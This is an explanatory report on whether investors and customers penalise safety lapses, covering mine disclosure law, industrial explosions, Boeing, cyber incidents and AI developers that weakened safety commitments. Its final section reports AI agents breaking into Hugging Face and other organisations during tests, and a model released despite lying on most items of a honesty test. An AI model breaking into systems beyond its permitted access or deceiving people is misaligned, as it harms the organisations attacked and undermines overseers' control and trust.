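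### Press reports of workplace fines

Davidson, Worrell and Cheng (1994), in *The Effectiveness of OSHA Penalties*, studied share prices around the dates of press reports from 1979 to 1989 that OSHA had penalised a company. The shares fell, but the size of the fall was unrelated to the relative size of the penalty, the number of violations (other than record-keeping ones), or whether the penalty followed an employee's injury or death.

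The last of these results counts against the outcome view, which implies that a penalty for a death should cost shareholders more than a penalty for a missing guardrail. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because OSHA fines a company some time after a fatal accident, by which time the share price may already have reacted to the death.

Correct pricing does not explain the pattern well either, because worse violations should have caused larger falls. OSHA's inspectors set penalties partly by how many workers a hazard threatens and how likely it is to cause a severe accident, so the size of a penalty is some indication of the danger. A large penalty may also predict real costs to the company. *Heterogeneous Effects of Regulatory Enforcement* (Watson, 2025) linked surprise OSHA inspections to census data on individual plants and found that high fines reduced employment and made closure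 more likely, while low fines had the opposite effect. Investors who worked out these consequences should have reacted differently to high and low fines.

The fall fits the view that investors had not known about the violations. Perhaps they took any reported penalty as a sign of poor management and did not read further. Newspapers also choose which penalties to report, so the study cannot show how investors reacted to unreported ones.

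### A disclosure law for mines

On 5 April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. The mine had received more than 600 citations for safety violations in the previous 18 months, according to State of the Planet, a Columbia University website. Congress responded with a section of the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, that required mine owners to include their safety records in the reports they file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They also had to file a special notice, Form 8-K, within four business days of receiving an imminent danger order, which inspectors issue when they find a condition that could kill or seriously injure someone before the company can fix it.

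Hardly any of this information was new. Since 2000 the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) had published violations and injuries on its website, and it usually posted inspection results within 24 hours. But the records were awkward to use. Berkshire Hathaway, for example, owned PacifiCorp through another subsidiary, and PacifiCorp owned two-thirds of the Bridger Coal Company, which owned the Jim Bridger mine in Wyoming. An investor in Berkshire Hathaway would have had to trace a chain like this for every mine.

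Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, used the law to test whether it matters where a public fact appears. They first tested whether mines became safer, using a method called difference-in-differences. They measured the change at mines the law covered and subtracted the change over the same period at mines it did not cover, whose owners did not file with the SEC. The change at the uncovered mines shows what would probably have happened without the law, for instance because of better equipment.

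The table illustrates the method with citations per 1,000 inspection hours. The "before" figures are close to the averages in the study, but the "after" figures are invented.

| Mines | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered by the law | 80 | 66 | −14 |
| Not covered | 100 | 95 | −5 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −9 |

A drop of 9 from 80 is about 11%, which is also what Christensen and colleagues estimated from the real data. Injuries that kept a miner off work for at least a week fell by 13% relative to the other mines.

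The method works only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the law. Christensen and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups' trends in the years before the law. They also found that the two groups responded in the same way to a 2006 safety law, which Congress passed after earlier mining disasters and which applied to every mine. This makes it less likely that public anger after a disaster affects listed companies more.

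After companies had to include severe citations in their financial reports, inspectors issued fewer of them, but they also issued fewer of the minor citations that companies did not have to report. If inspectors had only become reluctant to issue severe citations, they should have issued more minor ones.

Safety had a price. Coal output per hour of work fell by 7.1% relative to the other mines. Christensen and colleagues assumed a wage of $25 an hour and four tons of coal an hour at $50 a ton, so labour costs came to 12.5% of revenue. A 7.1% loss of productivity therefore cost about 0.9% of revenue. (The paper's abstract mistakenly gives 0.9% as the fall in productivity itself.)

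### How the shares of mine owners responded

Christensen and colleagues collected 206 Form 8-K filings about danger orders and measured each company's return relative to the market. They left out filings that coincided with earnings announcements and some of the 35 filings from Alpha Natural Resources. For comparison, they also examined 551 orders that had appeared only on the MSHA website before the law took effect.

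| News | Window | Average abnormal return | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All filings about danger orders | 2 days | −0.41% | −0.20% |
| Coal mines | 2 days | −0.77% | −0.70% |
| Other mines | 2 days | −0.14% | −0.13% |
| First filing by a company with several | 2 days | −2.02% | −1.80% |
| Later filings by those companies | 2 days | −0.55% | −0.54% |
| Order on the website only, before the law | 5 days | Close to zero | Close to zero |
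| Order on the website and in a filing | 5 days | −0.70% | −0.81% |

The overall fall of 0.41% is significant only at the 10% level, short of the usual 5% standard. The true average could be anything from a fall of nearly 0.9% to no fall at all. The results for coal mines are more certain.

The main estimate changed little as the paper developed. An earlier draft, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, put the average fall at 0.39%. The abstract of the published version, *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (2017), reports the same effects on citations, injuries and productivity but gives no percentages. In the working paper, the median five-day return was 1.15 percentage points lower when an order also appeared in a filing, but Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* puts the difference at 1.40 points.

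If these falls are real, investors sometimes react before an accident happens, which contradicts the strictest form of the outcome view but not a milder one. Mining disasters with many deaths tend to happen in coal mines, so investors may have reacted to those filings because they remembered Upper Big Branch. They may also have reacted because coal mining really is more dangerous.

The size of the fall is consistent with investors pricing risk correctly. By the expected-loss formula, a drop of 0.41% is right if an order raises the chance of losing 40% of the company's value by about one percentage point. But if investors were pricing risk correctly, the price should have moved when the order appeared on the website, not when a filing repeated it days later.

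Anyone could have looked up information about the danger. The results fit best with investors who did not think it worth the effort to find, but who reacted when it appeared in a document they already read. The larger response to a company's first filing supports this, because later filings contained less that was new to investors.

Some investors may have sold because they disliked owning unsafe mines, regardless of the effect on profits. Mutual funds cut their holdings by 0.7% more in quarters when a danger order appeared on the website, and by another 0.9% when the company also filed a notice. Funds that advertised themselves as socially responsible cut theirs by a further 15.7%, but they owned only about 0.3% of the average company. Their extra selling came to roughly 0.05% of its shares, which can hardly have moved the price much.

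### Did the price fall because production stopped?

A danger order requires the company to stop work and withdraw its miners from the affected area until it has removed the hazard. The SEC's *Mine Safety Disclosure*, the rule that implemented the law, refers to "shutdown orders". Investors might therefore have been reacting to lost output rather than to the danger.

For a large company, the lost output looks too small to explain the average fall in value. Suppose a company owns 24 equal-sized mines, about the average number in the study, and its yearly revenue equals its market value. If an order closed one entire mine for a week and the company never made up the lost output, it would lose 1/24 of 1/52 of its yearly revenue, or 0.08% of its value, which is a fifth of the average fall. A company with only one mine would lose 1.9%, so the objection could hold for small firms.

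Orders issued before the law also stopped production, but share prices barely moved in the following five days. Lost output alone therefore cannot explain why prices fell only after companies also had to file a notice.

This comparison is also weak because it is between two different periods. After Upper Big Branch, investors may have expected regulators to follow a danger order with tougher action, which would have made the same order more expensive. The method also subtracts the market's return but does not adjust for the share's own drift. If coal shares were trailing the market by 25% a year after the law, an ordinary five-day window would show a fall of about 0.5%, most of the 0.70% in the table. Steady drift would not explain why shares fell almost four times as much around first filings as around later ones, but that difference is significant only at the 10% level.

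Two other studies of the same law found no reaction in share prices. *Setting Materiality Thresholds for ESG Disclosures* (Olsen et al., 2020) examined the safety records in coal companies' regular reports, and *How Disclosure Requirements Move Markets* (Awuah-Offei et al., 2020) was a preliminary study of one mining company and a similar competitor. Neither directly contradicts the findings on danger orders, because a quarterly report may describe a violation from months earlier, and it comes with financial results that can move the price much more.

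Olsen and colleagues also found limited evidence that shares fell after accidents with several deaths, and no evidence in most cases with a single death. These findings fit better with the idea that investors respond to what an accident will cost the company than with the idea that they respond to any visible harm.

### Publicity that works without shareholders

In 2009 OSHA adopted a national policy of issuing a press release whenever an inspection led to a fine of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. To study how this affected other employers nearby, Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, compared the neighbours of facilities fined just above the threshold with the neighbours of those fined just below it. Since OSHA had not announced the threshold, employers had no reason to try to keep their fines below it, and the two groups of facilities should have differed only in publicity.

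OSHA applied the rule loosely, so crossing the threshold raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Johnson's *Online Appendix* shows that inspectors then found 0.40 fewer violations per inspection at other facilities in the same industry within 5 km. If the press releases caused all of that drop, each one prevented about 1.7 violations per inspection (0.40 ÷ 0.24), a 73% fall from the average of 2.3 without a press release. Within 50 km, the fall was about 30%. Johnson also found fewer injuries.

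He estimated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release. A 2017 draft, *Regulation by Shaming*, had put the number at 40 or more, but the later figure covers a much wider area. Safety+Health's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) explains that the 210 figure combines the 30% improvement across about 311 inspections within 50 km with an older estimate that an inspection reduces later violations at the same facility by 48%. These rounded numbers give about 194. The finding that publicity about violations changed what other employers did matters more than the exact figure.

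Johnson did not measure share prices, so his study does not establish whether investors reacted. He found that a press release reduced violations within 10 km by about 1.8 per inspection where unions were strong, but had no detectable effect where they were weak. He infers that employers feared workers would use the bad publicity to demand safer conditions or higher pay.

Employers may also have feared that workers would report them. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, studied 554 OSHA press releases from 2003 to 2023. Tips from whistleblowers rose about 15% at nearby facilities in the same industry, though the effect faded after roughly six months. OSHA carried out about 14% more inspections in response to tips, and injury rates fell over the next two years. Tips rose only when news outlets covered the press release, and mostly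 in states with high union membership. Some of the improvement that Johnson attributes to workers' bargaining power may therefore have come from a greater risk of inspection.

Managers of the listed mines probably had reasons beyond the share price to improve safety. Suppose a coal company's yearly revenue equals its market value. Safer working would cost it 0.9% of that value a year, and each danger-order filing would lower its value by 0.77%. To break even, it would have to avoid more than one filing a year, unless fewer injuries also saved it money, but the average company in the study made only 1.35 filings in four years. Christensen and colleagues suggest that managers may have felt personally shamed by the disclosures, or paid more attention to safety because they had to certify the figures every quarter, but the study could not measure how much either mattered.

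## How large the penalty after an accident is, and whose harm counts

Even if investors mostly ignore the erosion of safety practices, managers might stay careful for fear of what an accident would do to the share price. The price can fall sharply after a major disaster, but most accidents cost shareholders far less than the famous ones. Among the famous disasters, BP lost more than a third of its value within seven weeks of the Deepwater Horizon explosion. Capelle-Blancard and Laguna cite estimates that Union Carbide lost 27% in the month after the 1984 gas leak at its plant in Bhopal, India, and that Exxon lost nearly 9% in the three weeks after the Exxon Valdez oil spill.

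### The typical loss

Capelle-Blancard and Laguna studied 64 explosions at chemical plants and refineries from 1990 to 2005. On average, the owner's market value fell by 1.3%, or $306 million, over two days. The loss exceeded $1 billion in a tenth of the cases. Even among the deadliest tenth of the explosions, the median loss was only 1.6% over three days. The owners of the sites of the two worst explosions, BP's Texas City refinery in 2005 and a French chemical plant where 30 people died in 2001, each lost about 3% of their market value.

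Other studies find losses of a similar size or smaller. When the Buncefield oil depot in England exploded in 2005, the four oil companies involved lost an average of 0.58%, and *The Buncefield oil depot explosion* reports no panic selling. *Market Reaction to Environmental Disasters* (Cherkasova and Zakharova, 2024) examined 80 accidents in the oil, chemical, mining and energy industries, mostly between 2000 and 2020. The average abnormal return over eleven days was −0.82%, and most accidents had no statistically significant effect.

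Returns in that study ranged from −32% to +30%, with a standard deviation of 8.66%. Dividing by √80 gives a standard error of 0.97 percentage points for the average, which is larger than the average itself, so the true figure could be zero. Unrelated news can also move share prices over eleven days. PBF Energy's shares rose 30% after an oil spill in December 2021, and the spill is very unlikely to have been the reason.

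Cherkasova and Zakharova found no sign that investors had become harsher over the two decades, even after the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change. They also cite a review of four decades of research covering more than 100 environmental events. The average fall was about 2% but the median was only 0.6%, evidently because a few disasters pull up the average.

A $306 million loss to shareholders gives a firm little reason to spend money on safety. A measure that lowers the yearly probability of such an accident by one percentage point is worth only about $3 million a year to them. For an accident like Deepwater Horizon, the same measure would be worth hundreds of millions, but few managers expect an accident that large.

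### Casualties and toxic releases

Capelle-Blancard and Laguna then compared the explosions with each other, using a regression to estimate the effect of each feature while holding the others constant. Each additional death or serious injury was associated with a further loss of $164 million over three days, with a 95% confidence interval of $86 million to $242 million. A toxic release was associated with a further loss of about $1 billion, but the interval is wide, from $190 million to $1.82 billion, partly because the data recorded only whether a release had happened, not how severe it was.

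The $164 million figure is far more than companies usually pay for a casualty. BP's civil settlements over Texas City, for example, came to about $11 million for each person killed or injured. The difference may not mean that investors overreact to visible harm, because an explosion that kills more people has usually also destroyed more of the plant and is more likely to bring new regulation. The estimate is also in dollars, so a few accidents at very large companies can strongly influence it.

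Six months after the explosion, casualties no longer had a statistically significant effect on returns, whereas the additional loss from a toxic release had grown from 1.7% to 12%. Investors may have overreacted to the casualties at first, although six-month returns are too variable to confirm this. Capelle-Blancard and Laguna suggest that investors may have needed months to work out what the pollution would cost, and that they may also have come to see the polluting firms as riskier.

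### When a bad record counts

Firms that had already had several accidents since 1980 lost more value after the next one. If share prices already reflected a firm's record, the loss should have been smaller, because an accident at a firm known to be dangerous is less of a surprise. Investors may pay little attention to a bad record until another accident reminds them of it.

Capelle-Blancard and Laguna offer a different explanation, which is that investors put an accident down to bad luck if the firm has a good record. This can be perfectly rational. Suppose investors think that 5% of firms are dangerous, with an accident risk of 2.5% a year, and that the rest have a risk of 0.5%. Bayes' rule then gives these estimates, ignoring the years between accidents:

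| Accidents so far | Probability that the firm is dangerous | Estimated yearly risk | Increase after the latest accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.60% | |
| 1 | 21% | 0.92% | 0.32 points |
| 2 | 57% | 1.64% | 0.72 points |
| 3 | 87% | 2.24% | 0.60 points |

The second accident raises the estimate more than twice as much as the first, even though these investors fully account for the record at every stage. If they had initially thought that half of all firms were dangerous, the first accident would have raised the estimate the most. The larger losses therefore do not prove that investors had neglected the record. Courts and regulators may also treat repeat offenders more harshly, which would make a later accident more expensive.

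Telling these explanations apart would require checking whether firms with bad records already trade at a discount between accidents. The closest evidence comes from Japan. According to Cherkasova and Zakharova, Makino studied 18 chemical accidents at listed Japanese companies between 2005 and 2012 and found that share prices fell after the accidents but did not reflect risk information the firms had disclosed beforehand. This supports the view that investors neglect firms' records, but the sample is small.

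Under either explanation, the penalty is weakest for a firm whose safety practices are eroding but that hasn't yet had an accident. Its first accident will probably look like bad luck, and investors will conclude that something is wrong with the firm only after the second or third.

### Boeing in 2024

Boeing's shares recovered quickly after the first 737 MAX crash, which killed 189 people. The company's record was very different by 5 January 2024, when a door panel tore off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in mid-flight. Nobody died, but Boeing's abnormal return over seven trading days was −10.95%.

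*Stock Market Reaction to the Recurring Incidents at Boeing* (Cró, Moutinho and Martins, 2025) examined that incident and seven other events in the first half of the year, none of which killed anyone. Its short window runs from the day before each event to the day after, and its long window extends to the fifth day after.

| Event | Boeing, 3 days | Boeing, 7 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5 January: door panel torn off in flight | −5.95% | −10.95% |
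| 6 February: official report on technical problems in the 737 MAX | −2.23% | −2.32% |
| 1 March: cargo door found open after landing | −3.14% | −4.14% |
| 7 March: emergency landing | −2.30% | −10.29% |
| 8 March: landing gear broke after landing | −4.25% | −9.46% |
| 11 March: sudden dive over the Tasman Sea | −8.34% | −8.98% |
| 25 May: plane swayed from side to side in flight | −1.97% | −2.31% |
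| 23 June: fault in cabin pressure | −1.30% | −1.95% |
| Average | −3.69% | −6.30% |

The average overstates the evidence because the long windows for 7, 8 and 11 March share many days, so it counts much of the same fall three times. Counting those three events as one lowers the seven-day average to about 5.2%. That is still large for events without a death, and it contradicts the strictest form of the view that people judge safety by outcomes. The report of 6 February is especially interesting because it contained investigators' findings rather than news of another accident.

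Investors also had practical reasons to sell. An audit by the US regulator found failures in 33 of 89 tests of 737 MAX production, and Ryanair, which flies only Boeing aircraft, postponed 30% of its deliveries. These problems would have cost Boeing money even if investors had not cared about safety.

Shares of Boeing's competitors rose over three days, by an average of 2.11% for Airbus and 2.50% for Embraer, a Brazilian manufacturer. This suggests investors expected airlines to move some orders away from Boeing. Airline shares as a whole did not change significantly, but airlines with the most Boeing aircraft in their fleets lost 1.47%, while those with the fewest gained 1.15%.

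### Passengers can leave

Air crashes are a useful comparison for chemical explosions because most of the victims are customers. Passengers who fear for their lives can fly with another airline. In *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes*, Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998) examined other airlines' share prices to test whether investors expect passengers to switch. If investors do, airlines flying the same routes as the airline that crashed should gain the most. They found evidence both of switching and of damage to the industry as a whole.

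Whether a crash helps or hurts competing airlines seems to depend on the number of deaths. Ho, Qiu and Tang (2013) found in *Do airlines always suffer from crashes?* that the airline that crashed lost more value when more people died. Its competitors gained value after crashes with few deaths but lost value after major disasters, perhaps because those disasters frightened people away from flying altogether.

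Investors also care whose fault the crash was. Mitchell and Maloney (1989), in *Crisis in the Cockpit?*, found that airlines lost value after crashes they had caused, but not after other crashes. The same applies to manufacturers. According to Cró and colleagues, Krieger and Chen found that aircraft makers' shares fell by nearly 0.5% soon after a crash, kept falling for weeks if the aircraft might have been to blame, and rebounded if it was not. Chalk (1987), in *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety*, estimated that the manufacturer lost an average of $21.3 million when a fatal crash raised doubts about the aircraft's structure. He concluded that regulation and lawsuits could not explain all of the loss.

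Direct evidence that passengers leave an airline after a crash is weaker. Fatal crashes between 1960 and 1985 hardly changed demand for the US airlines involved before the government deregulated the industry in 1978, and there are only weak signs that they did so afterwards. Scheraga and Ornstein argue in *Market forces and airline safety* that the large share price movements after crashes reflect the use of airline shares as short-term investments, and give airlines no direct reason to improve safety.

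### Neighbours have to sue

Pollution mostly harms people who do no business with the polluter. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) compares the fall in firms' share value after news of environmental violations with the legal penalties they faced. It covers 478 violations from 1980 to 2000, with documented fines for 148 of them, according to a summary by Mirova, an asset manager. Fines and damages averaged $13.2 million, and cleanup or compliance costs averaged $93.2 million.

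In the pollution study, firms lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, and those with larger penalties lost more. Little or none of the loss was therefore reputational, whereas in accounting fraud the reputational loss was several times the legal penalties. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the pollution study and confirmed its result. In more recent data, share prices fell by less, and the reputational loss was still statistically insignificant.

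The likely explanation is that people punish a firm when they fear for themselves. Lenders will charge a firm more for its next loan after learning that it falsified its accounts, because they could be the next to lose money. A refinery's neighbours may never have bought anything from its owner, so they have no business to take elsewhere, and the owner's customers can keep buying the same petrol at no risk. The neighbours can only sue or complain to a regulator, and the share price falls by what investors expect those lawsuits and complaints to cost the firm. The British study of regulatory fines fits this explanation well, since it found a reputational loss only when the misconduct had harmed customers or investors.

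Studies of accidents in several industries also support this. Carpentier and Suret, whose work Cherkasova and Zakharova summarise, studied 161 accidents reported on the front page of the New York Times over 50 years. Share prices fell on average, but airline accidents and government interventions accounted for much of the fall. After environmental accidents, the loss had disappeared a year later. Kowalewski and Śpiewanowski studied 44 accidents at potash mines and found that prices fell more after natural disasters such as floods than after other accidents. A flood is nobody's fault but can destroy a mine, so investors seem to have reacted more to the cost than to the blame.

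The evidence from chemical explosions is harder to reconcile with this. The explosions mostly harmed workers and neighbours, yet a toxic release added $1 billion to the loss, nearly ten times the average legal and clean-up cost of an environmental violation. The two results may still be compatible, because a release from an exploding plant is probably much worse than an average violation, and the lower end of the confidence interval for the added loss is only about twice that average cost. Capelle-Blancard and Laguna say that more evidence is needed to test whether expected legal penalties explain the loss.

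They also found that explosions in continental Europe cost shareholders 1.25 percentage points more than those in the United States, and explosions in Japan 1.8 points more. Earlier studies had found larger falls after news of pollution in developing countries than in the United States and Canada. If share prices fell only because investors expected legal penalties, the falls should be largest where enforcement is strictest. Strict regulation may reassure investors that an accident is not a sign of something worse.

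Like customers and unlike neighbours, workers deal with the firm directly, but Johnson's results suggest that they can put much pressure on it only where unions are strong.

If reputation adds little when a firm harms outsiders, the law has to provide nearly all the deterrent. Wehrly's *CEJS Fellowship Summary* sets out the standard theory that legal and reputational penalties together should equal the harm to society. Suppose a spill does $500 million of harm and the firm has a 50% chance of being held liable. If it loses no customers, the legal penalty must be $1 billion for the expected cost to match the harm. If it would lose $200 million in business whatever the courts decide, a $600 million penalty is enough.

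Penalties are hard to predict. In *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs*, Lott, Karpoff and Rankine (1999) could explain very little of the variation in legal penalties between cases. Investors who try to price a firm's carelessness towards its neighbours must therefore guess the size of the penalty as well as the chance of an accident. Limited liability also caps what shareholders can lose, however large the penalty.

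### A warning from cyber incidents

Averages over many events can look more certain than they are. *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues, 2024) studied cyber incidents at listed North American firms from 2012 to 2022. The average abnormal return over three days was −0.89%, close to the results of earlier studies. It was significant at the 1% level by the usual test, but not significant at all after two corrections.

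One correction allows for the fact that a share often becomes more volatile around an incident, so its variation in calm months is a poor guide. The other allows for events that are related to each other. If several similar firms report attacks in the same week, their shares will tend to move together, and ten such falls are weaker evidence than ten unrelated ones. For N events with a standard deviation of σ and an average correlation of ρ, the standard error of the average is

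σ × √[(1 + (N − 1) × ρ) / N]

The table applies this to an average of −0.89% over 100 events. The standard deviations and correlations are invented.

| Assumption | Standard error | Average ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 3%, no correlation | 0.30% | −2.97 |
| σ = 4.5%, no correlation | 0.45% | −1.98 |
| σ = 3%, correlation of 0.05 | 0.73% | −1.22 |
| σ = 4.5%, correlation of 0.05 | 1.10% | −0.81 |

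A correlation of only 0.05 is enough to make a highly significant result insignificant. The estimated loss is still 0.89%, but chance could easily have produced it.

Data breaches still cost firms an average of 1.3%, and incidents at healthcare firms cost 5.21%, but Celeny and colleagues found no significant effect for ransomware, which locks a firm out of its own systems. This roughly fits the explanation based on customers, since a data breach often exposes customers' information, and patients' medical records are especially sensitive. But testing many subgroups will produce some significant results by chance.

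The studies of industrial accidents raise the same doubts. The chemical explosions were spread over 16 years, so correlation between them probably matters little. But Capelle-Blancard and Laguna measured each share's normal variation before the explosion, which doesn't account for higher volatility afterwards. The dollar losses had a standard deviation of $1.8 billion. Dividing by √64 gives a standard error of $225 million, so the average loss of $306 million is only 1.4 standard errors from zero. The estimates for casualties and toxic releases are more reliable, because they come from comparing the explosions with each other and allow for unequal variation.

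## Weakened commitments and safety incidents at AI developers: how investors and customers responded

AI developers publish some of their safety promises in safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test their models for and what they will do if they find them, such as blocking certain requests, guarding the model against theft or halting training. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, the major US developers promised governments that they would keep to their frameworks (Gallagher, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*). When a developer rewrites such a promise, anyone can compare the two versions and date the change, which is seldom possible when a refinery cuts maintenance.

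### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, matching each level of capability with a set of safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that situation. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise.

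Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished.
- Governments had acted slowly and now cared more about competitiveness than safety.
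- One company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND had judged that the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

All three stem from a collective action problem, to use the new policy's term. The danger depends on what every developer does, and a company that stopped alone would fall behind while the others continued.

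Anthropic has replaced the promise with a public list of safety goals. It grades its own progress towards them but does not treat them as hard commitments. It also publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and outside experts must review it in certain circumstances.

Withdrawing the promise counts as erosion of safety practice, though less clearly than damaged O-rings do. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original, also said that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had given in to it. A promise that rewards a company for misreading its own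 tests may protect people less than it appears to, and the regular reports give outsiders information they did not have before. But the company can also now keep training when its safeguards fall short, which the old policy ruled out.

Shareholders could reasonably have welcomed the change. Gallagher writes that a slowdown under the old policy would have been commercially devastating. Removing that possibility raises expected profits, and much of any added harm would fall on people who aren't shareholders. Anthropic's shares did not trade publicly until November, so there was no public share price to check for a reaction.

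### Changes at other developers

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, published grades for nine developers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the institute's reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause near specified danger thresholds. Anthropic still received the highest grade, a C+.

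The grades come from seven outside reviewers, several of them prominent critics of the industry, and four of the nine developers did not answer the institute's survey. These are reasons to be careful with the grades, but they matter less for the finding about pause commitments, which anyone can check against the published policies.

Developers have also kept a promise on paper while arguing that it did not apply. Gallagher describes two cases:

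- In August 2025 xAI's framework barred it from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later xAI released a model that scored 71.9%, and explained that the limit did not cover a model designed for coding.
- In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classed as highly capable in cybersecurity. By Gallagher's reading, its framework then required safeguards against the model acting on aims of its own. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the standard. It argued that the wording was ambiguous and that the rule applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test.

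No independent body could settle such a dispute before the model went on sale, so investors who wanted to know whether OpenAI had broken its own rule would have had to interpret the framework themselves.

### Revenue after the change

Anthropic's customers could have punished it quickly, because most of them pay for what they use and can cut back at short notice, unlike the airlines that had ordered from Boeing. Two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and neither had a long-term contract, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

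There is no sign that customers punished Anthropic for its new safety policy. Its reported run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was $14 billion on 12 February, twelve days before the policy took effect, and over $30 billion by 6 April.

These figures don't rule out the possibility that the change lost Anthropic business, because demand was growing fast enough to hide a large loss. Growth from $14 billion to $30 billion in 53 days averages about 1.4% a day. If a tenth of the company's business had left in protest, growth at that rate would have replaced it in about a week.

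Christensen and colleagues compared mines covered by the disclosure law with mines that were not. Comparing the developer with a similar one that had kept its promise might reveal a penalty in the same way, but the reviewers found that the other leading developers had weakened their commitments too. Worried customers therefore also had few alternatives. The danger that a pause was meant to prevent would fall on the public at large, so customers had no more reason than anyone else to fear for themselves. Karpoff and colleagues found little or no reputational loss in that situation.

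### Responses to the incidents of 2026

The risks became more visible between July and September. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic (30 July), Meta (5 August) and Google (18 September) then disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations during tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* notes that Google's breaches had happened in May and that the company disclosed them only after the Wall Street Journal inquired. Until then, investors in Google's parent company, Alphabet, did not know about the breaches and were as uninformed as Thiokol's investors had been.

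#### Customers

Anthropic's growth slowed in the quarter of the incidents. Its revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third, according to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), so quarterly growth fell from about 147% to 47%. If the incidents reduced third-quarter revenue by a tenth, growth without them would have been 63%. A penalty of that size is possible, because nobody knows how fast the company would have grown without the incidents.

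Other explanations for the slowdown are more likely than a safety penalty, however. Very few companies can more than double their revenue every quarter for long. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's listing documents, attributes the slowdown to models that users disliked, concerns about how long one model's data was kept, and stronger competition, particularly from OpenAI. Customers leaving Anthropic over break-ins would have been unlikely to choose OpenAI, whose agents had attacked Hugging Face. By the end of October, Anthropic's run rate had reached $81 billion, well above the $68 billion implied by its third-quarter revenue.

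Losing a large number of customers would hurt Anthropic quickly. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts the company's commitments to buy or lease computing power and other infrastructure at about $895 billion, with almost $70 billion due within twelve months. Anthropic owes that money whether or not customers keep using its models, so its managers have a strong reason to worry about trust even while revenue is rising.

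#### Courts and regulators

Official penalties were small or still uncertain. Reuters reported on 30 September that the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The investigation apparently began before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, so it may not have been a response to the attack. Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that a coalition of advocacy groups is also suing Anthropic and other developers for knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm.

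California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but Gallagher notes that the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is about 0.0001% of Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in its last private funding round. BP's record fine was a share of BP's value about 400 times as large. SB 53 also could not have penalised Anthropic for dropping its promise to pause, because the company had published a separate, thinner document to comply with the law.

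#### The developers themselves

The most expensive responses came from the developers. On 28 September OpenAI halted the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because its researchers had raised safety concerns. It also confirmed in November that it had paused training to improve its security controls, according to CoinGape's *Anthropic and OpenAI Employees Raise Safety Concerns Over Unreleased AI Models*. Anthropic stopped giving its models live internet access during internal tests.

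On 30 November, Anthropic postponed the training of its next model from November to January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said no incident had prompted the delay.

It is hard to tell how much fear of a market penalty contributed to any of this. In September, Amodei had published an essay urging the industry to slow down, and ten days later Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that the company also told prospective investors that steady releases drive its revenue. From the listing documents, thezvi concluded that Anthropic would slow down only if the rest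 of the industry did too. The November delay went further than that, but it lasted only six weeks.

### Share prices after AI incidents

Of the four developers that disclosed break-ins, only Meta and Alphabet had publicly traded shares at the time. Neither company is a good test of whether investors care about AI safety, because both earn most of their money from advertising. If AI models accounted for a tenth of such a company's value and an incident destroyed a tenth of that, the shares should fall by 1%, which is less than they move on an ordinary day.

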